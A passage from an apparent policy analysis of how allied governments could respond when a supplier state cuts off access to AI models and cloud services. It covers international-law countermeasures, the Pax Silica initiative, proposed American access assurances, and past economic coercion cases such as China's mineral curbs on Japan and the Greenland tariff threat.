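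WTO members must also bring complaints about broken trade rules to the WTO rather than judge them alone. Its appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing. An EU regulation lets the EU retaliate when a ruling is blocked this way. China, Japan and the EU, but not the United States, have joined a substitute appeals procedure, so a Chinese complaint against a European export ban could end in a binding ruling.

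### May one state take countermeasures for another?

Under Article 42 of the articles on state responsibility, the injured state is normally the one to which the breached obligation was owed. Article 48 lets other states demand that a breach stop if the obligation was owed to a group that includes them or to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*, "towards all"). The drafters could not settle whether those other states may also take countermeasures. In Article 54 they wrote only that the articles do not affect any right to take "lawful measures".

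When a state coerces one EU member, the response involves all 27. Jackson and Paddeu test two examples. In one, the EU imposes new customs duties that exceed its WTO commitments. In the other, it makes members withdraw operating licences from the coercing state's companies, which would break some members' investment treaties. The coerced member may take such measures if the coercion was unlawful, but it is less clear whether uninjured members may carry out the same order.

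The Commission has argued in the past that in trade matters the obligations and the conduct belong to the EU alone, so its members need no justification. Jackson and Paddeu reject this because the members also signed the WTO agreement, and other countries never agreed that the EU's internal division of powers would release them from their obligations. The Commission's argument also doesn't work for an investment treaty to which the EU is not a party. An uninjured member therefore needs its own legal basis, and Jackson and Paddeu examine four.

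- **Countermeasures in the general interest.** This would work if the ban on intervention were owed to all states and if any of them could enforce it. Jackson and Paddeu find no persuasive evidence that economic intervention breaches such an obligation. EU members also disagree about the enforcement right. Estonia, Ireland, Italy and Poland accept it, France rejects it, and Denmark and the Netherlands leave the question open.
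- **Countermeasures by proxy.** The injured state would ask others to act on its behalf. Costa Rica has endorsed the idea for cyberattacks, but general practice does not support it.
- **Practical necessity.** Members gave trade powers to the EU, so without a joint response the injured member could not reply at all. Jackson and Paddeu answer that this was the members' own choice, and that a country which did them no wrong should not lose rights because of it.
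- **The EU's special character.** A single market means that harm to one member spreads to the rest. Economic harm is not the same as a breach of a duty owed to those others, however, and few states have accepted special rules for the EU.

The paper's conclusion is convincing on the law as it stands, but narrower than it may seem. It leaves aside coercion aimed at the EU itself, such as a threat meant to make it repeal an EU law, where the EU could claim to be the injured party. It also accepts that the EU may take the decision if only the injured member carries it out, for example through a special tax on the coercing state's services there. And much of Annex I can be used without breaching existing obligations.

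Allies outside the EU have an even weaker case. Japan has no shared market with Portugal and has not given anyone its trade powers, so it would need one of the first two arguments if it broke an obligation in order to help Portugal.

### Three responses to the same cut-off

Suppose a supplier state orders an AI company to stop serving Portuguese hospitals until Portugal repeals a tax on digital services. This costs Portugal €40 million a year, and lawyers agree that the order is an unlawful intervention.

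| Response | Obligation at stake | Could Portugal's injury justify it? | Could uninjured allies join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% duty on €160 million of imports | WTO tariff caps | Yes, since it would raise €40 million | Disputed; Jackson and Paddeu think not |
| Refusing export licences for chipmaking machines | WTO ban on export restrictions | Probably not, as the damage could reach billions | Only with a security defence |
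| Withdrawing the operating licences of the supplier state's cloud companies | Investment treaties, where they exist | Possibly, if the loss is similar | Yes, for allies with no such treaty or other commitment |

The duty is the easiest measure to match to the injury, but Portugal cannot impose it alone because the EU sets tariffs for all its members. Every uninjured member would therefore face the objection about its legal basis for acting. The supplier state could do little with that objection at a paralysed WTO, but could use it to justify its own retaliation.

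The export ban would be disproportionate because it would punish the supplier state's entire chip industry for an injury to forty hospitals, and most of the harm would come a year or more later. The Netherlands might still refuse licences if it could show a threat to its own security.

Withdrawing licences would immediately hurt the supplier state's companies and their Portuguese customers. It would also expose governments to claims by those companies. In three cases over a Mexican tax on soft drinks, arbitrators refused to let Mexico defend itself against American investors by calling the tax a countermeasure against the United States. Poland, Romania and several other eastern EU members have investment treaties with the United States, so they would face this risk if the supplier state were American. Under EU rules, existing licences would in any case be the last to be affected.

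The allies could act together much more safely through retorsion. They could delay an agreement that the supplier state wants, end voluntary cooperation on its export controls or let contracts lapse. They would not have to prove that the order was unlawful, and Japan could join on the same terms as Spain. But they can refuse only what they do not already owe, and close allies have usually promised each other a great deal.

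Jackson and Paddeu suggest that the EU could argue that serious economic coercion breaches a duty owed to all states, which would let every state respond. Many countries in the Global South have long wanted the law to take economic coercion more seriously, so the argument might find support. But those countries often have Western sanctions in mind, and the same rule could let them break their own obligations to the EU in response to EU sanctions.

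## What if the supplier state is itself an ally?

Allies can more easily use joint purchasing and economic pressure against China than against the United States, which supplies most of the AI models and cloud services they depend on and belongs to the G7 and NATO. If the United States causes a cut-off, its officials will be in the meetings where allies decide how to respond. Any NATO member could still call for talks under Article 4, but the alliance decides by consensus, so the United States could block any further NATO action. The G7 likewise publishes only what all its members accept. American officials would also hear which hospitals had lost their software and which ally had offered to help.

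In 2003, NATO members bypassed French objections to the defence of Turkey by using a committee that France had left decades earlier. They could not bypass the United States this way, because it sits on all of NATO's committees. They could meet elsewhere without it, but the United States produces more than half of the G7's economic output, so such a group would have much less influence.

Allies can organise without the supplier state, consult it inside the alliance, or ask it to limit its own power to cut them off.

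### Organising without the supplier

Two days after the June order, the prime ministers of Japan and Britain signed the *Japan-UK Joint Declaration on Economic Security Cooperation* in London. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to "consult on instances of economic coercion and consider appropriate responses". The same paragraph deals mostly with critical minerals, so the drafters probably had China in mind, but it names no country and would cover American coercion equally well. It would probably not have covered the June order, which came without a demand. The two governments also wrote that export controls should be "narrowly defined", and the June order was not, because it applied to every foreigner.

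Japan and Britain also promised to update the CPTPP, including on economic coercion. The trade agreement's members include Canada, Australia and Mexico but not the United States. Adding a consultation clause would give a customers' group an existing treaty and regular ministerial meetings to work through. However, the EU, which has more public computing capacity to share than most CPTPP members, is not part of the agreement.

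European governments are trying to build more of their own technology. At a conference on 3 December 2026, the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced joint AI projects by eight European companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the conference that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. In one of the projects, ASML and Mistral plan to develop computing capacity together. Because these are industrial projects, they would at best give a customers' group more to share in a few years.

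The more such a group could do, the more likely Washington would be to retaliate. Brookings, which expects pressure through chip licences, tariffs and security ties, thinks mid-sized countries should go ahead anyway. If they dropped every independent project for fear of seeming anti-American, they would have to accept priorities set in Washington.

That risk should be taken seriously, because pressure on allies sometimes works. *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?* (Deni, 2026) questions the common view that coercion is ineffective. In September 2026, after almost two years of American demands for Greenland, the United States signed an agreement with Denmark and Greenland that lets it expand its military presence there. It did not get ownership of the island, and a 1951 agreement already gave it broad military rights there, so it is hard to say how much the threats added. But officials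 in Washington could easily conclude that they helped.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Most of the states likely to join a customers' group already belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement about expanding access to AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Germany and the Netherlands among the later members.

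The declaration creates few obligations. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology at every level, and intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. They accept no duty to supply one another or to consult before or after a cut-off, and the text does not define a trusted partner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that, unlike the withdrawn American rule of January 2025, Pax Silica attaches no licensing requirements to access. This makes it more welcoming but leaves members without a rule to invoke. Six months after Pax Silica's launch, the June order shut out all six of Washington's founding partners.

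European governments had doubts before the EU joined Pax Silica. In March 2026 France, and by its own account seven other member states, asked for clarification and challenged Washington's refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* recounts that France had called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission reassured governments that the declaration was "not legally binding" and planned to seek confirmation that the EU would get advanced chips without export restrictions. A promise on chips would not have covered the models that Europeans lost access to nine days later. The Commission signed on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

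On 15 November the United States and nine partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* describes it as a non-binding agreement that does not divide production or technology among the signatories. The EU had not yet signed, and had reservations about vague definitions and its freedom to regulate. Officials at the same meeting discussed five proposed working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security and resilience, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Either group could draft a duty to warn partners before restricting a model, though no such duty is among the announced topics.

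Washington may expect more of members than the declaration requires. In the draft letter of August 2026, the State Department ruled out "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement and called a signature on the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment", according to a Reuters article carried by the Taipei Times (2026). An American official told Reuters that countries could not also join China's competing framework. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. The draft is undated, and the State Department would not comment on it.

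Brookings notes that the draft never names China. If Washington used the draft against an independent group of American allies, they could fairly answer that a group that meets when a member loses a service duplicates nothing, because Pax Silica contains no duty to consult or to supply. They would find it harder to answer the other half of the test, conflicting expectations. Washington would have little reason to object to allies lending each other computing capacity, but it might well object if they promised to refuse new American terms during a crisis or to prefer one another's suppliers.

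Two further facts favour the group. Two months before the draft became public, Japan and Britain, both founders of Pax Silica, promised to consult each other, and there is no public sign that Washington objected. The Commission also obtained an explicit American commitment that Pax Silica would complement the G7's work on economic security, not replace it. Allies that built their group on that work could cite that commitment to Washington. If Washington expelled them from Pax Silica anyway, they would lose shared investment opportunities but no guaranteed supply, because the declaration guarantees none.

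### Who should belong?

A group cannot exclude every supplier state, because many of its most useful members, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, are suppliers. It makes more sense to exclude a member only from consultations about a cut-off it ordered. The United Nations Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but the permanent members have largely ignored this rule. An exclusion rule therefore has to work without the excluded state's cooperation. The simplest way is to let the chair call the meeting without inviting that state.

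The United States could join the group and help when China cuts off a member. Its membership would strengthen the group against Beijing and make the group look less hostile to Washington. But American officials would then see the group's plans, including its plans for responding to an American cut-off. Allies would do better to deal with Chinese coercion through the G7 and keep a separate group, without the United States, for models and cloud services.

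Brookings proposes a joint AI programme that would begin with Europe, Japan and South Korea and later admit countries such as Canada, India, Britain and Australia. Members could still make deals with American or Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or accept terms that undermined the group's security. An emergency group should instead start with states, including Britain, that can lend machines within hours and already trust one another's engineers. Brookings acknowledges that Japan and South Korea have unresolved worries about trust and technology transfer, which would matter more in an emergency than in a research programme. At least one member should also have a competent AI developer of its own, as France does, because an American order can cut off every other member at once.

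### Keeping the supplier in the conversation

Only the supplier state can lift its order, so allies need some way to talk to it. Consulting it makes most sense when it acts for security reasons that its allies share. Britain's AI Security Institute already knew Fable 5's safeguards, so its staff could have helped American officials judge how serious the jailbreak was.

For this to work, the supplier state would have to warn allied governments when it writes to the company, and send officials who can change the order to the meeting. Allies could still meet alone beforehand. In the Portuguese example, officials would hold the Saturday call without the supplier state, and ministers would invite it to join them on Monday once they had agreed on their questions. The supplier state would then learn what the group wanted to tell it, but not which member had the least spare capacity.

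The supplier state would keep large advantages. It can classify the evidence and offer exemptions to one ally at a time while the talks go on. The "trusted partners" talks at Evian never dealt with the power to withdraw access again, which an assurance would limit.

### What an assurance would contain

An assurance is a supplier state's promise to limit when and how it will cut off a partner. American companies cannot give one themselves. They can take measures that give partners more time, but these cannot stop a cut-off. Microsoft, for example, has promised to go to court to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Washington forced the company to suspend operations.

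Chavez set out the fullest proposal in July 2026. It would protect only allies and trusted partners that meet security commitments of their own, and only systems whose failure would harm the public, such as hospitals and power grids. The table compares its main rules with what happened in June.

| Rule | What Washington would promise | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | To cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach | Officials could have called the jailbreak a serious security breach |
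| Notice and time to cure | To state its legal authority and let the partner fix the problem first, except in narrowly defined emergencies | The order took effect at once, and allies had no warning |
| Lesser steps first | To try slower service or a supervised handover before a full cut-off | Commerce began with a full ban |
| Narrow scope | To restrict particular uses or users, where possible, before barring all foreigners from a model | Commerce barred all foreigners |
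| Continuity | To keep essential public services such as health care running even during a full cut-off | Foreign hospitals needed a licence like everyone else |

These rules would probably have forced officials to act more slowly or more narrowly in June, unless they had declared an emergency. That exception is hard to avoid, because if a model can help attackers break into power grids, a week's notice gives them a week to use it. But the state that wants to act would also decide what counts as an emergency. Chavez lists review among the terms an assurance could contain but does not say who would review a cut-off. Without an outside reviewer, a partner could complain that Washington had broken its promise but could not get a ruling.

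Chavez has held senior policy posts at Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and American companies would gain from an assurance that kept European customers loyal. But the central argument that only Washington can limit its own orders still holds.

### How earlier American promises have held up

The strongest precedent for an assurance from an allied supplier is Washington's promise on civilian GPS. The United States stopped degrading the signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the equipment to do so. A later president could not reverse that simply by signing an order. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a copy of a model on the partner's own machines. The GPS case also shows the risk of waiting, because Europe was already building Galileo when the 2007 commitment came, and it carried on. Chavez concludes that Washington should offer an assurance on AI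 now, while the EU is still writing its rules.

The American promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates shows how slowly an assurance can take effect. The two governments announced their AI partnership in May 2025 and planned to set up a working group within 30 days (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*). The White House authorised the chip exports only in November (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The working group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, where American officials called the promise "ironclad" (Middle East AI News, *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*).

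The Emirates also offered investment in return for the promise. At the same meeting, they reaffirmed a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, The National (2026) reported, a sum few allies could match. Eleven weeks later, the June order cut off Emirati users along with everyone else. The order did not break Washington's promise, which covered chips but not access to models.

In July the United States moved the Emirates into A:5, the export-control group for its most trusted technology partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The move gave the relationship a firmer place in American regulations. But Japan and most NATO members were already in that group in June, and membership did not protect them.

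Promises that rest on a president's signature are weaker still. President Biden ordered leading AI developers in 2023 to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, then introduced a voluntary version in June 2026. Executive Order 14086, which limits American surveillance of foreigners and gives Europeans a way to have complaints reviewed, survived the change of president. This is probably partly because American companies depend on it to move Europeans' data to the United States.

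### Making a promise hard to withdraw

Chavez would first write the rules into deals under the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington gives diplomatic and financial support to packages of American technology sold abroad. Companies would have to include features such as customer-held encryption keys and exit plans, and could not withdraw them at will. If the terms worked, Chavez would then have Congress make them law. Without that law, any new administration could drop the limits on cutting off allies, while the power to do so would remain in permanent statutes.

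Congress has limited such powers before. In 1988 it barred presidents from using emergency sanctions powers against books, films and other informational materials, and in 2020 a federal court relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A law on AI cut-offs would need similarly firm wording, because Congress often lets presidents waive limits on national security grounds.

There is some interest in a law. In August 2026 five Democratic members of the US Senate (2026) wrote to the administration asking for public standards, notice and a way to appeal against restrictions on AI models. They also asked how it would avoid disrupting allied users, and warned that allies might otherwise turn to Chinese models. But the senators were mainly concerned with American companies, and protecting an American developer might not help a Portuguese hospital, because the developer could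 win its appeal weeks after the hospital's service stopped.

The EU could discourage Washington from revoking an assurance by linking it to public contracts. Chavez suggests that American limits on cut-offs would give the Commission grounds to admit American providers to the middle levels of its proposed cloud law. If that recognition lapsed whenever Washington dropped the assurance, American companies would have a strong reason to defend the assurance. But the Commission would first have to accept a promise to cut off services only sparingly, and its draft asks for countries that cannot compel a company to disrupt a service at all.

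Allies could also ask the United States for a treaty with the whole group instead of a separate promise to each member. A cut-off the treaty didn't permit would then break international law, whereas many cut-offs now do not. The state that lost its service could consider countermeasures, and the other parties could at least demand that Washington lift the order. Two-thirds of the US Senate would normally have to approve such a treaty, and a later president might withdraw from it. But treaties usually require six months' or a year's notice of withdrawal, far longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had to comply with the June order.

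## How have allies responded in past cases?

Since 2010, governments have had several chances to help an ally under economic pressure. China applied the pressure in six of the seven cases below, and the United States in one. Most involve minerals or ordinary exports, which a country can store or sell elsewhere, so they are an imperfect guide to losing an online service, as happened with the AI models in June 2026.

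| Case | Pressure and demand | Help from allies | Allied pressure on the coercer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | China held back rare earths while Japan detained a fishing captain | American reassurance on defence | Joint WTO complaint about export quotas, 18 months later | Japan freed the captain in about two weeks; China ended the quotas in 2015 |
| Australia, from 2020 | China blocked goods worth about A$20 billion a year after Australia called for a COVID-19 inquiry | Public support | An American refusal to improve ties with China | China lifted the measures in 2023 and 2024 |
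| Lithuania, from 2021 | China blocked nearly all Lithuanian goods over the name of Taiwan's office | Taiwanese funds, American credits, EU approval of state aid | EU complaint at the WTO | The office kept its name; the EU let its case lapse |
| Rare-earth controls, 2025 | China required export licences during its trade dispute with Washington | Talks and plans | None by a group | China paused the October controls after three weeks and kept those of April |
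| Nexperia, 2025 | China stopped exports of car chips after the Dutch government intervened in the company | Talks | None by a group | China exempted civilian buyers after about a month |
| Greenland, 2026 | The United States threatened tariffs on eight countries to obtain the island | Joint statement | Tariffs ready for use; a frozen trade deal | Washington withdrew the threat after four days |
| Japan, from January 2026 | China cut off several minerals over a remark about Taiwan | Plans for shared stocks; talks with Washington | Statements of concern | No result after 11 months |

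### Japan's rare earths in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and Japan arrested the captain. Two weeks later traders reported that China was holding back rare earths bound for Japan, though Beijing denied any embargo. On 23 September Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, assured Japan's foreign minister that the US-Japan defence treaty covered the islands. Japan released the captain the next day.

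China got the captain back almost at once, but it is not clear that the fall in rare earth shipments was the reason. According to the OECD's *Trade Impacts of Economic Coercion* (2024), Japan's rare earth imports from China fell in October and November and rebounded strongly in December. The captain was home by October, although shipments that stopped in late September might only appear in October's figures. The fall was specific to rare earths and to China, and Japan's other suppliers sold as much as before or more.

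The United States, the EU and Japan responded jointly in March 2012 by complaining to the World Trade Organization about China's export quotas. Those quotas applied to all buyers, and Beijing had tightened them two months before the collision. Prices of some rare earths had risen more than tenfold by mid-2011. The three complainants won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in January 2015. This is the clearest success for joint action in the seven cases, but the quotas hardly mattered by then. According to The Business Times' *The rare-earth game*, buyers had redesigned products to use less of the metals and found other suppliers, and prices had returned to normal.

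Japan did more to protect itself by funding new supply. In 2011 a state agency, JOGMEC, and the trading house Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian rare-earth mining company. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell afterwards, but the OECD could not tell how much of the change came from new supply and how much from Chinese material arriving through third countries.

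### Australia and Lithuania

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. From May, China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine, stopped buying from some slaughterhouses and informally told importers to avoid Australian coal and cotton. That November its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including Australia's ban on Huawei.

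The affected Australian products lost almost all their Chinese sales, on average, within about a month. Growers found other buyers for the barley, but the OECD found signs that the price of bottled wine fell as exporters pushed it into other markets. It also found that some rival suppliers of live lobster seem to have earned higher prices in China. American coal producers also sold more there, so some companies in friendly countries profited from pressure that their governments had condemned.

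The strongest allied gesture was a promise in March 2021 by Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, that the United States would not improve its own relations with China while China was coercing Australia. No ally imposed trade measures on China in response. Australia filed its own WTO complaints, and relations improved after it changed government in May 2022. China reopened its market to Australian coal in early 2023 and dropped the barley duties that August, after Australia suspended its WTO case in return for a review of the duties. The wine duties ended in March 2024 and the last restrictions, on lobster, at the end of that year. The pressure lasted about four and a half years, and Australia kept its ban on Huawei.

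Lithuania got more practical help. In November 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and China demanded that it reverse the decision. That December, China's imports from Lithuania were about 90% lower than a year earlier. Only about 1% of Lithuania's exports had gone to China, so the greater danger was the pressure on German and other companies to drop their Lithuanian suppliers.

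Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme, and its state liquor company bought 20,000 bottles of Lithuanian rum that had been on their way to China. The United States offered $600 million in export credits, which help Lithuanian firms buy American goods but don't help those that have lost Chinese customers. The European Commission approved €130 million of state aid, which Lithuania funded itself. In January 2022 the EU complained to the WTO, and six other members, including the United States, Japan and Australia, asked to join the talks.

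Two years later the EU suspended the case, and it lapsed in January 2025. Some trade had recovered by then. The OECD found that machinery, chemicals and other industrial inputs regained part of their market fairly quickly, while food and timber suffered most. Lithuania did not change the office's name, which suggests that allied help made it easier to hold out, though the country also had little trade to lose.

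### Rare earths and car chips in 2025

China imposed export controls in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, but applied them to buyers in all countries. Companies needed licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and had to disclose sensitive commercial information to get a licence. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some European car-parts makers stopped production lines.

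On 9 October Beijing extended the controls to more minerals and to foreign-made products that contained them. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. G7 finance ministers discussed a joint response in Washington the following week, but on 30 October Trump and President Xi reached a bilateral deal in South Korea. China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States cut some tariffs and suspended one of its own export rules. ECFR notes that the EU had no part in the deal, though some European companies benefited.

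Even Washington got less yttrium than it expected. Yttrium is a rare earth that protects jet engines and chipmaking tools from heat, and it has no easy substitute. Customs data in Alper (2026), *US, Japanese officials discussed China's yttrium curbs ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, show no shipments to the United States in January, May or June 2026. The White House had to intervene in Beijing for one large American company that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month.

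The nearest parallel to a technology cut-off came that same October. Nexperia, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips used in almost every car. On 30 September the Dutch government used an old emergency law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages about 70% of its chips.

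Dutch ministers spoke to Beijing, Berlin and the European Commission. Meanwhile, Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico, and carmakers in Europe warned that they had only a few weeks of stock. No government had a reserve of these cheap parts, and carmakers need months to approve a substitute. On 1 November the White House announced that Nexperia's Chinese shipments would resume as part of the deal between Trump and Xi. China then exempted chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. Supplies remained unreliable into 2026 because the company's Dutch and Chinese halves were still in dispute.

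Europe's carmakers got their chips back because the United States and China struck a deal and the Dutch government backed down. The talks among Europeans may have encouraged the Dutch to do so, since they were under pressure from neighbours whose factories were at risk.

### The Greenland threat

In January 2026 a handful of European countries sent 36 soldiers, by von Daniels's count, to Greenland on a reconnaissance mission at Denmark's request. On 17 January President Trump announced tariffs on eight countries that opposed his plan to acquire the island. The rate was to start at 10% and, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s Greenland tariffs show the UK must prepare for a new era* (2026), rise to 25% by 1 June if there was no deal.

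The eight governments published a joint statement the next day and EU ambassadors held an emergency meeting. France asked the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Others preferred to negotiate, because they feared losing American support for a ceasefire in Ukraine and dividing NATO. The EU could respond faster with tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which it had approved in 2025 and then suspended. They would take effect on 7 February unless it extended the suspension. The European Parliament also froze its work on the EU's trade deal with the United States.

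On 21 January Trump withdrew the threat after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Davos and announcing the outline of an agreement on the Arctic. Possible reasons include European unity, the worst day in months for American share prices on 20 January, and Rutte's offer of something Trump could present as a success. Because all of this happened within four days, nobody outside the White House can say which mattered most. The EU's tariffs probably helped more than the French request, since they were only weeks from taking effect and needed no new vote.

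### China's ban on exports to Japan

The longest test of allied support is ongoing. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and so lead to a Japanese military response. Beijing demanded a retraction, warned its citizens against visiting Japan and renewed a ban on Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) to Japan for military purposes.

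China's commerce ministry tied the export ban to Takaichi's "erroneous" comments, according to Liu (2026), in *China bans certain rare earths and other exports to Japan*. Unlike most cases, this one therefore has a written link between the measure and a political decision. In February, China barred 20 Japanese companies and institutions by name and put 20 more on a watch list. This time the ministry gave Japan's "remilitarisation" and nuclear ambitions as its reason (Reuters, *China imposes export curbs on 20 Japanese firms over remilitarisation*, 2026). China barred another 20 in June.

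China's ban officially covers military uses, but investingLive's *China curbs rare-earth exports to Japan, Tokyo raises concerns with G7* (2026) reports that Chinese officials largely stopped reviewing export licence applications for Japan in several industries. Customs figures in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) and TG&VN's *Xuất khẩu đất hiếm của Trung Quốc sang Nhật Bản giảm 98%* show that the cuts are selective.

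| Chinese export | Main use | Shipments to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | High-performance magnets | None in the first half of the year |
| Yttrium | Jet engines, chipmaking tools | 18 tonnes from January to September, against 887 a year earlier |
| Some tungsten products | Cutting tools for car plants | None from early in the year |
| Molybdenum powder | Missile parts | None from January |
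| Rare-earth magnets | Motors | Down 35% in May from the month before |
| Germanium and graphite | Optics, batteries | Little change |
| Light rare earths | Magnets, polishing, catalysts | No major disruption |

The yttrium shortage is the most pressing. Realtid's *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall* reports that yttrium oxide cost $1,150 a kilogram outside China by October, 179 times its price two years earlier, while Chinese buyers paid about $9. The Financial Times reported on 20 October that Japan's stocks might last only a few more months. Two days later, chief government spokesman Minoru Kihara denied that the country would run out. A manager at a large Japanese electronics company said it was relying on its stocks and that new supplies were increasingly hard to get.

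The cost to Japan's economy is uncertain. In January an economist at the Nomura Research Institute estimated that losing Chinese rare earths for a year would reduce GDP by 0.43%, or about $17 billion. China has cut off only some of them, so the actual loss is probably smaller. But in more than two-thirds of the nearly 200 filings that mentioned rare earths in May and June, Japanese companies said export controls were hurting their business or could do so.

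Japan raised the ban with the G7 and the United States within days. At the Evian summit in June, Takaichi persuaded the other leaders to support national stocks equal to at least 90 days of demand, which members would release jointly, with help from the International Energy Agency. Infobae's *Sanae Takaichi denuncia en el G7 la coerción económica de China* (2026) reports that only companies that promise to buy less from the supplier behind the disruption could draw on them. This would stop firms from using the stocks and then returning to the same supplier, though the promise is hard to make if nobody else sells the metal.

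The stocks will come too late for this dispute. AsiaOne's *G7 sets up critical minerals alliance, platform to cut reliance on China* (2026) describes separate G7 plans to support the market for new supplies. These plans start with lithium and nickel, which are not among the minerals missing in Japan. Several allies doubted the American idea of minimum prices for new producers, so the leaders did not commit to it.

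Japanese and American officials and companies discussed yttrium and magnets on 10 September, and in October Japan asked the United States to help get China to ease the curbs. The United States had its own reasons to help, since American defence companies use Japanese parts that contain yttrium. It also warned that the shortage could limit its exports of jet engines to the Chinese aircraft maker Comac. But the truce it extended with China in September covers only the controls that China had paused. The restrictions on Japan were still in force in November, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. Takaichi and Xi shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November but held no talks.

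Takaichi has not retracted the remark, and she won a landslide election in February. Japanese companies have done most of the adjusting. Mitsubishi Materials, for instance, now gets about 70% of its tungsten from recycling.

### More help than pressure

Allies have usually chosen to help the target rather than put pressure on the coercer, but most of the help was talk or plans for later. Lithuania was the only target to receive substantial new money during the dispute, most of it from Taiwan, which had a direct interest in the outcome. Allies brought WTO complaints in two cases, and one of those complaints was about a broader policy. No group of allies imposed joint trade measures on the coercer, although the EU came close over Greenland.

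Japan's situation in 2026 shows the cost of this preference. At the price of two years ago, about $6 a kilogram, a year's supply of yttrium at Japan's 2025 import rate would have cost roughly $8 million. Buying that much at once would have raised the price, but even ten times that sum would have been small compared with the losses Japan now risks. Allies could have helped cheaply before the cut-off, but once it began, there was little yttrium left to lend.

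### Did joint action make the difference?

Companies often redirect their trade without help from governments. Ishikawa (2026), in *Does Economic Coercion Work?*, tested this on an earlier dispute, when China stopped buying Japanese seafood in August 2023 after Japan released treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Ishikawa tracked 213 products month by month. Sales to China of the 106 products it had been buying fell by 99.9%, while exports of those products to the rest of the world rose by about 30%. But exports of the other 107 products, which had never gone to China, rose by about 26%, so most of the increase might have happened anyway.

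Ishikawa therefore compared products by how much they had depended on China. After the ban, a product's sales elsewhere were 16.9% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of its exports that had gone to China. This is good evidence that exporters redirected their fish, though it doesn't show whether they earned as much from it. An earlier study by Ferguson, Waldron and Lim (2023) found a similar adjustment in Australia. Both countries could probably have withstood much of the pressure without an allied response, because they had other buyers.

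Yttrium is much harder to reroute than fish because only one country supplies it, and a hosted AI model is closer to yttrium in this respect. China exported 934 tonnes of yttrium from January to September 2026, 26% less than a year before, but its exports to countries other than Japan rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. Part of that rise was a recovery in sales to the United States, which had also gone short in 2025, but sales to Germany and South Korea grew as well. In principle, those countries could have passed some on to Japan, but China forbids foreign companies to transfer such goods to the Japanese organisations on its list, so a German firm that helped might lose its own supply.

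Past outcomes also depended on how much the pressure hurt the country applying it. China never restricted Australian iron ore because Australia supplied about 60% of its ore imports, and high ore prices kept Australia's total exports to China at record levels. When Chinese power stations ran short of coal in autumn 2021, officials released Australian cargoes that had been waiting in port. A study of eight Chinese campaigns by CSIS, a Washington think tank, republished by The Republic of Agora (2023), found that the pressure was mostly ineffective and that Beijing avoided measures that would hurt China itself. This gives Japan less protection now, because China earns very little from the minerals it is withholding.

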